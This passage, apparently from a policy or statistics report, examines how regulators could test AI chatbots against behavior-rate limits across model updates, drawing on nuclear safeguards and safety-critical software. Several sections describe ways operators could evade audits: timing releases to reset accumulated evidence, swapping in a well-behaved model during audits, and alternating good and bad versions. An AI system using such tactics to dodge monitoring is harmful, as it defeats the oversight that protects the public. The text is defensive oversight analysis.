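An amending regulation postponed these duties. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026). The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

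The EU's definition would work badly as a rule for interrupting the record because it depends on whether the change affected compliance. For a behavior-rate limit, the test is meant to determine exactly that, which may take months of observations. An edit that the provider had planned might also not meet the definition, even if it doubled the violation rate.

For most medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new clearance if a change *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule is a poor fit for software that changes every few weeks, so in 2022 Congress authorized predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a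 new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The ordinary rule still applies to any other change.

This approach suits a behavior-rate limit better because the parties agree on the test before anyone knows the result. The plan could state that new weights always interrupt the record, and that any other change interrupts it only if it fails a specified comparison. The second rule would prevent an operator from ending an unfavorable record with a trivial edit.

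For the comparison, the operator could replay a random sample of recent conversations through the old and new versions and have a classifier flag likely violations for people to read. If the classifier catches 80% of violations and clears 99.9% of clean replies, detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 violations per 1,000 replies would take about 49,000 replies from each version, but people would have to read only about 215 flagged replies in all. That is a modest amount of work for a company serving millions of conversations a day, though probably too much to repeat for every minor prompt edit. Operators could group minor edits into scheduled releases and test them together.

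A serious weakness of replaying conversations is that it tests the system the operator meant to release. The July fault in Grok came from code that added old instructions in the live product, and a replay through a clean copy could have missed it. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its 2025 bugs and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An inspector should also check the live product. Model Equality Testing requires only the text of the replies, so an inspector can run it through the same service the public uses and ask the operator to explain any difference that declared changes don't account for.

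## Restarting, pooling or discounting evidence after a change

An operator often replaces a version of a system while the inspector is in the middle of a test. Suppose the log-evidence has reached 3.0, and the open-ended test's threshold is 4.61. All of that evidence came from the old version, which no longer runs. The inspector can restart from zero, continue from 3.0, or keep part of the total. The right choice depends on what the inspector intends to claim.

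### Three claims that an update separates

An inspector might claim that a system's current version exceeds the limit, that some version has exceeded it, or that the yearly average exceeds it. These claims are equivalent if the system's rate never changes, but after an update, any of them can be true while another is false.

| Claim | Observations that count | What the inspector does at an update |
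|---|---|---|
| The current version exceeds the limit | Only those of the current version | Starts again from zero |
| Some version has exceeded the limit | All of them | Carries on from the same total |
| The service's average over a year exceeds the limit | A sample that represents the whole year's traffic | Nothing, but the running total is the wrong test |

A test of the current version needs to restart after a change, because the old version's violations could otherwise make a compliant new version fail. If an inspector carries over log-evidence of 3.0, the new version starts with a likelihood ratio of 20, which has to grow only fivefold to reach 100. A new version running exactly at the limit then has up to a 20% chance of reaching 100, compared with up to 1% after a restart.

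### Why the total can run on across versions

The same total is sound evidence for the claim that *some* version has exceeded the limit. In the betting game, each conversation multiplies the inspector's money by a factor that averages at most 1 if the probability of a violation, given everything so far, is at most p0. This holds whichever version is running. So if every version complies, the money never grows on average, even across an update, and the total remains an e-process. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is still at most 1%.

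The versions need not resemble each other. The operator may time the update by watching the log-evidence, because the probability in that condition is already conditional on the past. The inspector may bet on a different p1 for the new version, as long as they choose it before that version's first observation.

This is consistent with the 20% above. The 1% is the risk over the whole record, calculated before it begins. The 20% applies only to compliant operators whose total has already reached 3.0 by chance, which few ever do.

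Medical statisticians use the same argument to combine trials. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) applies it to CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine. US regulators wanted evidence that a vaccine's efficacy was above 30%. CureVac's trial recorded 83 infections among vaccinated people and 145 in the placebo group, which was not strong enough evidence. In a conventional analysis, the trial had then used up its alpha, so nobody could add patients and test again. With the betting approach, a €1 bet against 30% efficacy grows to €1.84 on the same data, and the next trial can start with that amount. Ramdas and colleagues note that investigators may decide whether to start another study after seeing earlier results.

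Pooled evidence counts against the claim that every version complied, not against any particular version. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) multiplies the evidence from two studies of depression in different countries and warns that a large product does not imply an association in both. A pooled finding of breach likewise means that some version, at some point, had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation. The finding is therefore not grounds for the inspector to have the current version withdrawn, and the operator can't rebut it by showing that this version complies.

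### A yearly average needs its own test

Suppose a service has 20 violations per 1,000 conversations in its first week and 0.5 per 1,000 in the other 51 weeks. With equal traffic each week, its average for the year is 0.875 per 1,000, which is within the limit. But an inspector reviewing 500 conversations from the first week would expect to find about ten violations, enough to take the log-evidence to 6.4, well past the threshold.

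If the same bad week came after 40 good ones, the total would rise that week from about −13 to about −7, with no finding. The yearly average would be the same in both cases, so the running total can't be a test of that average.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) illustrates the same problem with a forecaster who scores slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on every other day. A powerful test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, even though the rival is clearly better overall. The paper provides an e-process for the running average instead. By its formula, even with the best setting, detecting a system at twice the limit would take about 30,000 observations, compared with 11,900 for the ordinary bet. A finding would also show only that the average *to date* had been over the limit at some point, and the bad first week is enough to cause that.

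A simpler method is for the inspector to wait until the year is over, then draw conversations in random order from the whole year's logs, whichever version produced them. Each draw has the same probability of being a violation, equal to the yearly average, so the ordinary SPRT applies. Random draws also give busy weeks their proper weight, unlike a fixed quota of 500 a week.

### What a restart costs

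Suppose the new version in the opening example runs at twice the limit. The log-evidence then rises by 0.000387 per observation on average. An inspector who keeps the 3.0 needs another 1.61, which takes about 4,200 observations, or eight weeks at 500 reviews a week. An inspector who restarts needs the full 4.61, which takes about 11,900 observations, or 24 weeks. Overshoot adds about 600 observations to each figure.

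Frequent updates make this worse. If the operator releases a new version every 8,000 observations, or 16 weeks, a version at twice the limit adds only 3.1 to the total on average before it is replaced, and it reaches the threshold in just over a third of cases. If every version ran at twice the limit, an inspector who always restarted would need about 19,000 observations on average to make a finding, compared with 12,500 for one who carried the total over between versions.

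There is still a good case for always restarting. An operator who has found and repaired a fault can fairly object if violations from before the repair count against the repaired system. Xie says that after a break in a system's behavior, old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt. Restarting can also help the inspector, because a long compliant stretch lowers the running total and delays detection of a later breach. Suppose a system runs exactly at the limit for 20,000 observations and is then replaced by a version that runs at twice the limit. An inspector who restarts at the change will catch the new version in less than half the time it would take one who keeps the old total.

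Reviewer capacity, not the supply of data, limits the inspector to 8,000 observations of each version. A service with ten million conversations a day produces that many in just over a minute. An agency that reviewed 2,000 a week instead of 500 would have 32,000 observations of each version, which is plenty. If the operator has to keep its logs, the inspector can also finish testing a version after it is replaced, although any finding would then be about a version no longer in use.

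One argument for pooling evidence across versions of a service is that users deal with the service and rarely know which version answered them. An operator that ships ten bad versions in a row exposes them to as many violations as one that leaves a single bad version running. Pooling also keeps operators from gaining anything by timing their updates. It seems the better rule for fines and for judging an operator's conduct over time, but an order to withdraw or repair the current system should be based on that system's own record.

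Discarding earlier evidence can also be too lenient. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. As in the running example, the requirement was 99% confidence that the software failed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Meeting it took 4,602 demands without a failure. If a failure occurred, the engineers had to fix the fault, and the proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require it to pass the same test.

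That sounds strict, since it gives no credit for the successful demands before the failure. But it also throws away the bad news. Littlewood and Wright calculated how many clean demands the repaired software should have to complete if the failure remained on the record:

| The failure occurred on demand | Further clean demands required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
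| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The "new system" rule is too lenient after an early failure. Any system will eventually pass if it can retake the same test without limit. For example, a system that fails exactly 1 demand in 1,000 passes one attempt in a hundred.

Littlewood and Wright's calculation assumes that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair worked. But they concede that it isn't pessimistic enough if the repair introduced a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount.

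### Dividing alpha across restarts

Each restarted test can produce a false finding. If an operator releases twenty versions, all exactly at the limit, and the inspector tests each at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false finding is up to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

To keep the total at 1%, the inspector has to fix each version's share of alpha in advance, and the shares must add up to no more than 1%. If the number of versions is known, the shares can be equal. With twenty versions, each gets 0.05%, and the threshold for each rises from 100 to 2,000.

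If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the shares of alpha have to shrink with each new version. The k-th version can get alpha/(k(k+1)), as in the series used earlier for staggered tests. The first version then gets a half of alpha, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the total never exceeds alpha, however many versions there are. The waits below are for a version whose behavior rate is twice the limit, and they ignore overshoot.

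| Version | Share of alpha | Threshold | Log-evidence needed | Average wait in observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 20, equal shares | 0.05% | 2,000 | 7.6 | 19,700 |
| 1st, shrinking shares | 0.5% | 200 | 5.3 | 13,700 |
| 5th, shrinking shares | 0.033% | 3,000 | 8.0 | 20,700 |
| 20th, shrinking shares | 0.0024% | 42,000 | 10.6 | 27,500 |

The thresholds rise slowly on the log scale, but the evidence against a version that lasts 8,000 observations is still unlikely to reach them. With equal shares, the inspector would catch a version whose behavior rate is twice the limit less than one time in ten. On this reviewing budget, a lifetime guarantee is nearly incompatible with frequent restarts.

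A regulator could reasonably offer a weaker guarantee, such as a 1% risk per operator per year. An operator that releases a version every 16 weeks releases about three a year, so each version is allotted a risk of roughly 0.3%, with a threshold of 300 and an average wait of about 14,700 observations. Twenty versions would span six years, and the total risk over that period could reach about 6%. The regulator should publish that figure alongside the yearly one.

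The inspector can also divide alpha between claims, with half going to a pooled total that never restarts and half to the tests of individual versions. The pooled threshold rises from 100 to 200, so the pooled test needs about 1,800 more observations when the true rate is twice the limit. That is a modest increase for the ability to detect both a single bad version and a long run of them.

### Keeping part of the evidence

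Most updates are neither irrelevant to the violation rate nor a complete break with the past. If an operator rewords one line of a prompt, the old record is probably still a fair guide to the new version. So it is tempting to keep a fraction of the log-evidence. Each option below starts from 3.0:

| Share kept | Starting log-evidence | False-finding risk for a new version at the limit | Average wait at twice the limit |
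|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | up to 20% | 4,200 |
| Half | 1.5 | up to 4.5% | 8,000 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | up to 2.1% | 10,000 |
| None | 0 | up to 1% | 11,900 |

Carrying over any positive fraction of the previous version's evidence breaks the 1% guarantee for the current version. The inspector can justify doing so only with an outside reason to believe that the two versions behave alike, and the fraction has to reflect how strong that reason is.

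Engineers who certify safety-critical software have argued for decades about when evidence from before a change still counts. They call an argument from past operation "proven in use". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts such an argument only for an identical system under identical conditions, which they suggest might be "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is somewhat weaker evidence after the change, though it is hard to say how much weaker.

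Their method is conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers including Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Bishop. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one in detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 80% sure that the system meets a strict engineering goal and 95% sure that the latest change did not make it worse. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the analysis uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

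In one of the vehicle examples, confidence in the new version rises with the old version's clean record up to about 500 million demands, then falls. This happens because a belief that 95% of changes do no harm still allows all the harmful changes to happen to excellent systems. Under the worst-case prior they all do, so beyond that point, stronger evidence that the old version was excellent lowers confidence in the new one.

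Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption. The assessor must be equally sure that the change did no harm *however good the old version was*. Call that confidence φ. Given an unlimited clean record from the old version and n clean observations of the new one, the least confidence that the new version's rate is at or below p is

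φ(1−ε)^n / [φ(1−ε)^n + (1−φ)(1−p)^n]

where ε is the engineering goal. When n is zero, this equals φ. However long the old record, it can't make anyone surer of the new version than they are that the update was harmless.

Using the old record can still roughly halve the number of clean observations needed. If p is 1 in 1,000, ε is 1 in 10,000 and φ is 95%, the new version needs about 1,800 to reach 99% confidence. Without the old record, an assessor who was 80% sure that the new version met the goal would need about 3,600.

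Old evidence is worth much less with weaker assumptions and a finite record. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticize the "all-or-nothing" habit of reusing a record in full or discarding it. In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. The car doesn't change in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

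Applying this to a behavior-rate limit requires assuming that observations within each version are independent and have a constant failure probability. The formulas above also assume that no failures have occurred, but a compliant AI system may produce one violation per 1,000 conversations. Other variants of the method allow for rare failures.

Choosing the value of φ is a bigger problem, because it should come from the history of similar changes, and no AI developer is known to have published how often its updates raise the rate of a prohibited behavior. The design of some changes gives a reason to expect that they won't raise it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an added safety monitor that can only intervene to prevent failures, and an output filter that can only block replies is similar. But they also note that a change meant to improve performance doesn't necessarily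 improve safety, and many AI updates are meant to improve performance.

The burden of proof is also reversed in enforcement. This literature asks whether a system is safe enough to use, so a cautious assessor assumes the worst about the new version. An inspector alleging a breach has to err in the operator's favor and assume that the update may have fixed the problem. The old violations then carry no weight against the new version, and conservative discounting becomes a restart. Discounting is therefore better suited to approval decisions, such as how much testing a new version needs before release. Before counting old violations toward a finding of breach, the inspector would need evidence that the update did not improve the rate, for instance from replaying the same conversations through both versions.

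### Waymo's pooled miles

The best-known pooled safety record of an AI system belongs to Waymo, whose driverless cars carry passengers in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That record pools miles driven before and after many software changes.

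If the human benchmark is fair, this is strong evidence about the service's average, because the gap is far too wide for chance to explain over so many miles. It is much weaker evidence about the software on the road today. Suppose the newest release had driven 5 million of the 270 million miles and crashed as often as human drivers do. The pooled reduction would still be 82% if the earlier releases had averaged 83.5% fewer crashes. The newsletter article *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that every software update, equipment change or expansion into new areas can make past data less predictive.

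An average can also hide a specific weakness. Koopman and Widen warn that a vehicle may improve safety overall and still have unreasonably dangerous features. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. The regulator acted on this one kind of situation despite the cars' good overall record.

For the rarest outcomes, though, evidence has to be pooled across releases. Salako and colleagues cite a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet has a lower rate, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's entire record is slightly shorter than that, so no single release could drive nearly that far before being replaced.

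One compromise is to model how the failure rate changes from release to release. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used software reliability growth models to track how often human drivers had to take over during 51 months of Waymo's earlier road tests. However, such a trend describes the typical past update, and the next update may affect the failure rate differently.

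Waymo could settle part of the question by publishing miles and crashes for each release, at least for minor crashes that are common enough to count. A company can also limit the harm from a bad release by expanding its use in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose using safe operation at each scale to justify the next. This would suit a chatbot even better than a car, because if a service has ten million conversations a day, a new version that handles 1% of them still produces 100,000, far more than any inspector could read. The other 99% stay with a version that already has a track record.

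## Violations spread across reporting periods or versions

If the log-evidence resets to zero with every new version, an operator that knows this can release one whenever the total nears the threshold for finding a violation. Richter and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which a vendor that knows when an audit will happen swaps in a well-behaved model until it is over. They propose continuous auditing by a regulator who poses as an ordinary customer. That prevents the swap, but it doesn't help if the operator controls when the test restarts.

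Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for more than fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It first inspected a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, in 1969 (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*). Anyone planning to divert plutonium from such a plant would know roughly when each accounting period ends and how large a discrepancy the inspectors tolerate.

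### The material balance

A reprocessing plant handles plutonium mostly in solution, so inspectors can't count items. They do bookkeeping instead:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

With perfect measurements, the result would be zero unless plutonium had gone missing or stuck to the equipment. Real measurements have errors, so the IAEA expects a nonzero result at any plant of this kind. The inspector raises an alarm only if the result is large compared with its standard deviation, σ. An alarm threshold of 1.65σ gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.3σ.

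These percentages are the counterparts of alpha and beta. The agreements under which the IAEA works did not specify them. According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed figures in 1977 for the amount to detect, the time allowed, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. For plutonium the amount is 8 kg, roughly what someone might need for a bomb.

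At a large plant, a yearly test would probably miss the loss of 8 kg of plutonium because of measurement error. In *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) consider a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3%, which they call reasonably small. σ is then 24 kg, and the smallest loss with a 95% chance of detection is 79 kg. (The paper prints 92 kg, but 3.3 times 24 is 79.) If someone took 8 kg, the test would raise an alarm about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody took anything.

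Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an older, worse estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. With a measurement error of 1%, Miller calculated the smallest reliably detectable loss as 246 kg, or about thirty bombs' worth.

### Abrupt and protracted loss

A yearly balance also comes too late. The IAEA estimates that a country could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal weapon parts in one to three weeks. Researchers therefore developed near-real-time accounting, in which staff estimate the balance every month, week or day without emptying the plant.

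Near-real-time accounting produces a long series of balances, and testing each one separately brings back the problem of repeated looks. Cobb (1981), in *Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting*, judged sequential tests particularly well suited to such data. Neighboring balances share an inventory, so an error in measuring it affects both. If staff overestimate the plutonium in the tanks on 31 January, January's balance will look too good and February's will show a loss that never happened. Statisticians transform the series to remove this dependence before testing it.

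The right test depends on whether a thief takes 8 kg at once (an abrupt diversion) or in small amounts that add up to 8 kg (a protracted diversion). Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared the SPRT, Page's test (the CUSUM) and a modified version of it on simulated balances. They looked for the best test against each pattern of loss, separately measuring the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt one.

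*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* explains that an inspector cannot have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection, so any comparison of tests has to assume a particular pattern of loss. By 1995, researchers were trying eight sequential tests on simulated losses at the planned Rokkasho plant.

Burr and colleagues report that less frequent balances are better at detecting a loss, such as theft, that is spread over a long time. When the inspector calculates one balance for the whole year, errors in the intermediate inventories cancel and the small losses accumulate. A test that must also detect sudden losses has to reserve part of its false-alarm allowance for them.

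### A loss that straddles the year-end

*Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) distinguishes period-driven testing, in which the inspector decides at fixed dates whether to raise an alarm, from data-driven testing, in which the inspector decides as the data arrive. Yearly decisions are convenient because many plants shut down and clean out their equipment once a year, which makes the plutonium easier to measure, but a thief can also plan around a fixed schedule.

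Suppose someone diverts 3.3σ of plutonium evenly from July of one year to June of the next. Each yearly balance then contains a loss of 1.65σ, which equals the alarm threshold, so each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. The chance that both tests miss the loss is 25%, so the probability of detection is 75%. It would have been 95% if the same diversion had run from January to December, within a single balance.

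Burr and colleagues compared the yearly test with a CUSUM that never restarts, tuned to give one false alarm in about twenty years. In their simulations, the chances of detection were:

| Pattern of loss | Yearly test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3σ in a single balance period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65σ in a single balance period | 50% | 96% |
| 3.3σ spread over July to June | 75% | 79% |

The paper also gives 89% for the CUSUM in the last row, without explaining the difference, so it's hard to say how much the CUSUM helps against a loss that straddles the year-end. Its advantage against a sudden loss is much clearer.

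Burr and colleagues favor running both tests together and dividing the false-alarm allowance between them. One such combination detected the straddling loss 88% of the time. A moving twelve-month total did best, at 95%, but only because they assumed the inspector knew the loss would last twelve months. They also found that restarting the CUSUM every January brings back the original weakness.

The yearly test is less likely to detect a loss that is spread more thinly. If the thief takes the same 3.3σ in equal parts over four years, the chance of at least one alarm is about 60%. Part of that 60% is due to chance, since four yearly tests have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is missing.

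### What inspectors add to the statistics

Because the balance can't reveal a loss of 8 kg at a large plant, the IAEA also watches how the plant operates. Ehinger and Johnson report that an inspector was on duty in each of three daily shifts whenever the Tokai plant in Japan was running. At Rokkasho, inspectors identified just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels as relevant and helped calibrate them. The IAEA also uses seals, cameras and instruments that continuously record the solution in the tanks.

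Monitoring the process can expose a diversion that the material balance would miss. Frey, Bakel and colleagues (2011), in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, imagined an operator who deliberately leaves some fuel undissolved so that 8 kg of plutonium goes out with the waste over 90 working days. By their calculations, the operator would have to make a relatively large change to the temperature, acid concentration or reaction time, which existing instruments would easily detect.

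Such monitoring depends on trustworthy instruments, and much of the data comes from the operator. Burr and colleagues describe a thief who replaces stolen solution with another liquid of the same density, so the tank readings don't change. They note that nobody has yet settled how to authenticate the operator's data.

Near-real-time accounting has a mixed record in practice. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a leak of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months, according to Lyman. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accounting staff were the first to notice the discrepancy, but they noticed it late.

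Even a prompt alarm is not conclusive. Richet's *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014) describes four Japanese plants where these signals help IAEA analysts decide what to follow up.

### How behavior differs from plutonium

A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium over three years can build the same bomb as one who takes it in a night, so inspectors have good reason to keep adding up discrepancies for as long as a plant runs. At Tokai, the gap between the plutonium that reactors were estimated to have shipped and the amount the plant measured had reached 206 kg by 2003, after about 25 years, or roughly 8 kg a year. Japan later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained.

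A behavior rate doesn't accumulate in this way. If a chatbot ran slightly over its limit last spring and has been well under it since, there is no growing stockpile of violations. Under a yearly limit, the months under the limit offset the months over it. A regulator therefore has to decide which period or versions the limit covers, and nuclear practice alone doesn't justify a running total with no end date.

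An AI inspector has two advantages over a nuclear inspector. The AI inspector can reduce sampling error by reading more conversations, whereas repeating a measurement in a badly calibrated tank repeats the same error. An operator can also keep last year's conversations for later inspection, but nobody can go back and measure last year's plutonium solution.

Operators also differ in motive from a thief who wants plutonium. Few want violations, though some may accept them to save money with a cheaper model or a weaker filter. An operator may also update often for good reasons and weaken the test unintentionally.

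Resetting the test at each model update splits the evidence just as resetting it at year-end does, except that the operator chooses when to update.

Suppose a system runs at twice the limit for 16,000 observations, or 32 weeks at 500 reviews a week. The inspector uses the open-ended test with a threshold of 100 and restarts it with each version, although the versions differ only in name.

| Versions released | Observations of each | Chance of finding any version in breach |
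|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 76% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 60% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 32% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 8% |

One boundary weakens the test about as much here as in the nuclear example. But a software company can easily release a version every four weeks, while a plant has only one year-end boundary a year. At that pace, the test is nearly useless for detecting a doubled violation rate, even though the public is exposed to as many violations as in the first row.

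### Rules that make resets less useful

The most effective remedy is to run the pooled test in parallel, with a total that never restarts. If the inspector gives this test half of the 1%, it detects the system in the table about 68% of the time, however many versions the operator releases.

An operator could still get around the parallel test by alternating between good and bad versions. Suppose every other version runs at twice the limit and the rest at half of it, with 8,000 observations of each. The average is 1.25 per 1,000, which is over the limit, but each bad version adds about 3.1 to the log-evidence and each good one subtracts about 5.2, so the total falls. The inspector therefore needs to keep testing individual versions with the other half of the 1%. Those tests would catch each bad version about 27% of the time, and at least one of four bad versions about 70% of the time. A CUSUM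 that also runs across versions can give an early warning, because a good version can't push it below zero. This is close to the combination that Burr and colleagues recommend for plutonium.

Advance notice of changes has precedents in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA requires updated design information whenever a country plans a modification that matters for safeguards, and a 2026 draft from the UK government would generally give operators 15 days to declare a change in a plant's design information. For an AI system, notice alone adds little statistical evidence, since an inspector working at the usual pace would read only about 1,000 more conversations in 15 days. It is more useful as an order to preserve the old version's logs and settings. It also gives the inspector a list of declared changes to compare with those that outside tests detect.

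A published release calendar would do more, because an operator that has to fix its routine release dates before the inspector's results come in can't choose them based on the log-evidence. Keeping the running total secret would also prevent this, but only until the operator learned to estimate it from its own logs.

A minimum observation period should be measured in conversations reviewed rather than days in service. For example, an inspector could be barred from closing a version's record until the agency has reviewed 20,000 of its conversations, using stored logs if the version is no longer in service. The open-ended test would then catch a version whose rate is twice the limit about 85% of the time. With a new version every four weeks, however, the agency would have to review 5,000 conversations a week, ten times as many as in the running example. The operator's release schedule largely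 determines that workload, so it seems fair to make the operator pay for it.

The last option is to grant a reset only when the operator shows, by replaying the same conversations through both versions, that the new one has a lower violation rate. This rule has to apply whether the evidence is for or against the operator. An operator who could choose would request a reset when the log-evidence was +3 but not when it was −3, and so would erase only the evidence against it. The inspector must not choose either, because dropping only the totals that favor the operator would raise the risk of a false finding. Even under a strict rule, an operator could let the rate rise in one version, lower it in the next and earn a reset for the improvement. A reset should therefore affect only the test of the current version and leave the parallel total unchanged.

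### The developer's objection

Developers would reply, with some justification, that penalizing updates delays safety fixes. A service with ten million conversations a day that runs at twice the limit exceeds the allowed number of violations by 10,000 a day. Making its operator wait 15 days to release a fix would expose the public to 150,000 of these excess violations. Developers might also save up small fixes to avoid the paperwork, or leave a minor fault alone because repairing it would draw the inspector's attention.

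The objection defeats any rule that makes an urgent repair wait, but it is much weaker against the others. A parallel test or a log-keeping requirement doesn't delay a release. An operator can declare an emergency fix on the day it is released and run the replay afterwards. If the replay shows a real reduction, the inspector can date the reset from the day of release. Under that rule, a safety fix is the only kind of update that clears the record of the version in use.

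A developer that makes such a repair will still have the old violations in the parallel total. It may resent that, particularly if it found the fault itself, but the total supports only a claim about what earlier versions did, which the repair did not change. The regulator can take a prompt repair into account when setting the penalty.

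## When a crossed threshold justifies declaring a breach

An operator accused of exceeding a behavior-rate limit will ask what the inspector has shown. The inspector's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The observations were a random sample of the conversations that the limit covers, and reviewers labeled them correctly.
2. The inspector fixed the test, including its threshold and starting point, before seeing any of them.
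3. The evidence crossed the threshold.
4. A compliant system would rarely produce evidence that crosses it.
5. Therefore, the system exceeded the limit.

A published test plan establishes the second premise, and anyone with the record can check the third by arithmetic. The fourth is a theorem, but it depends on the first two. The 1% false-finding risk accounts only for chance in the sample. Suppose an unnoticed labeling fault makes a compliant system cross the threshold in one test in fifty. The risk of a false finding is then about 3%, and cutting alpha from 1% to 0.1% lowers it only to about 2.1%. A regulator may reduce false findings more by having people reread the violations than by raising the threshold.

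Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Crossings are rare among compliant systems, but breaches may be rare too.

### How probable a breach is after a crossing

Alpha is the probability of a crossing if the system complies. This can be very different from the probability that the system complies given that there was a crossing, which is what a court wants to know.

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 50 run at twice the limit and 950 run exactly at it. If the test has a 90% chance of detecting each system over the limit, the regulator will on average make 45 correct findings. With alpha at 1%, it will also make an average of 9.5 false findings, so about 83% of its findings will be correct. With the same detection rate and alpha at 0.1%, about 98% will be correct. The table gives the share of correct findings for other mixes of systems.

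| Share of systems over the limit | Findings correct, alpha 1% | Findings correct, alpha 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

For a system at twice the limit, the stricter alpha raises the SPRT's average length from 9,900 observations to about 15,200, which adds almost eleven weeks of reviewing.

These percentages are too low in one respect, because few compliant systems will be exactly at the limit. If only a fifth of them are and the rest are at half the limit or lower, the 83% rises to 96%. But the percentages also depend on every label being correct. With the labeling fault described above, the 83% falls to 61% and the 98% to 69%.

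The same reasoning applies to a single record. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives the standard Bayesian rule that the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. For two fixed rates, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds of a breach were 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 100, the odds become 100 to 19, which is a probability of 84%.

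Nobody knows the right starting odds, since no such limit is in force and no history of findings exists. A regulator could estimate them by surveying a random sample of systems before enforcement begins.

### Standards of proof

In most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more probable than not. Some civil matters require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. These standards do not correspond to values of alpha, so a test at the 1% level does not provide 99% proof. If only 1% of systems exceed the limit, a finding at that alpha is correct 48% of the time, which does not meet even the "more probable than not" standard.

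A court also should not take its verdict from the table, because it judges one operator on all the evidence, which might include complaints, internal messages or a faulty update in the logs. The 5% in the example describes other companies, and an operator can fairly object to being judged by their conduct. It seems best for the regulator to use base rates when it chooses alpha, before any case arises, and to leave them out of its case against a particular operator. The inspector can then testify that a compliant system had at most a 1% chance of ever producing such a record, and the court can weigh that with the other evidence.

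A regulator may also want the penalty to grow with the strength of the evidence. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because an analyst who plans a 5% test and then reports a strong result at 1% loses the original guarantee. Chugg and colleagues explain that e-values, which are single readings of an e-process, limit the *expected* harm even when the analyst chooses the significance level after seeing the data. Suppose the regulator measures the harm of a wrongful penalty in fixed units and never imposes a penalty whose harm, if wrongful, would exceed the current e-value. For a compliant operator, the e-value averages at most 1, so the expected harm is at most one unit. A value of 1,000 could then support a penalty ten times as heavy as a value of 100. The regulator has to use the current value, because the highest value so far has no such guarantee.

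### Whether the reason for stopping matters

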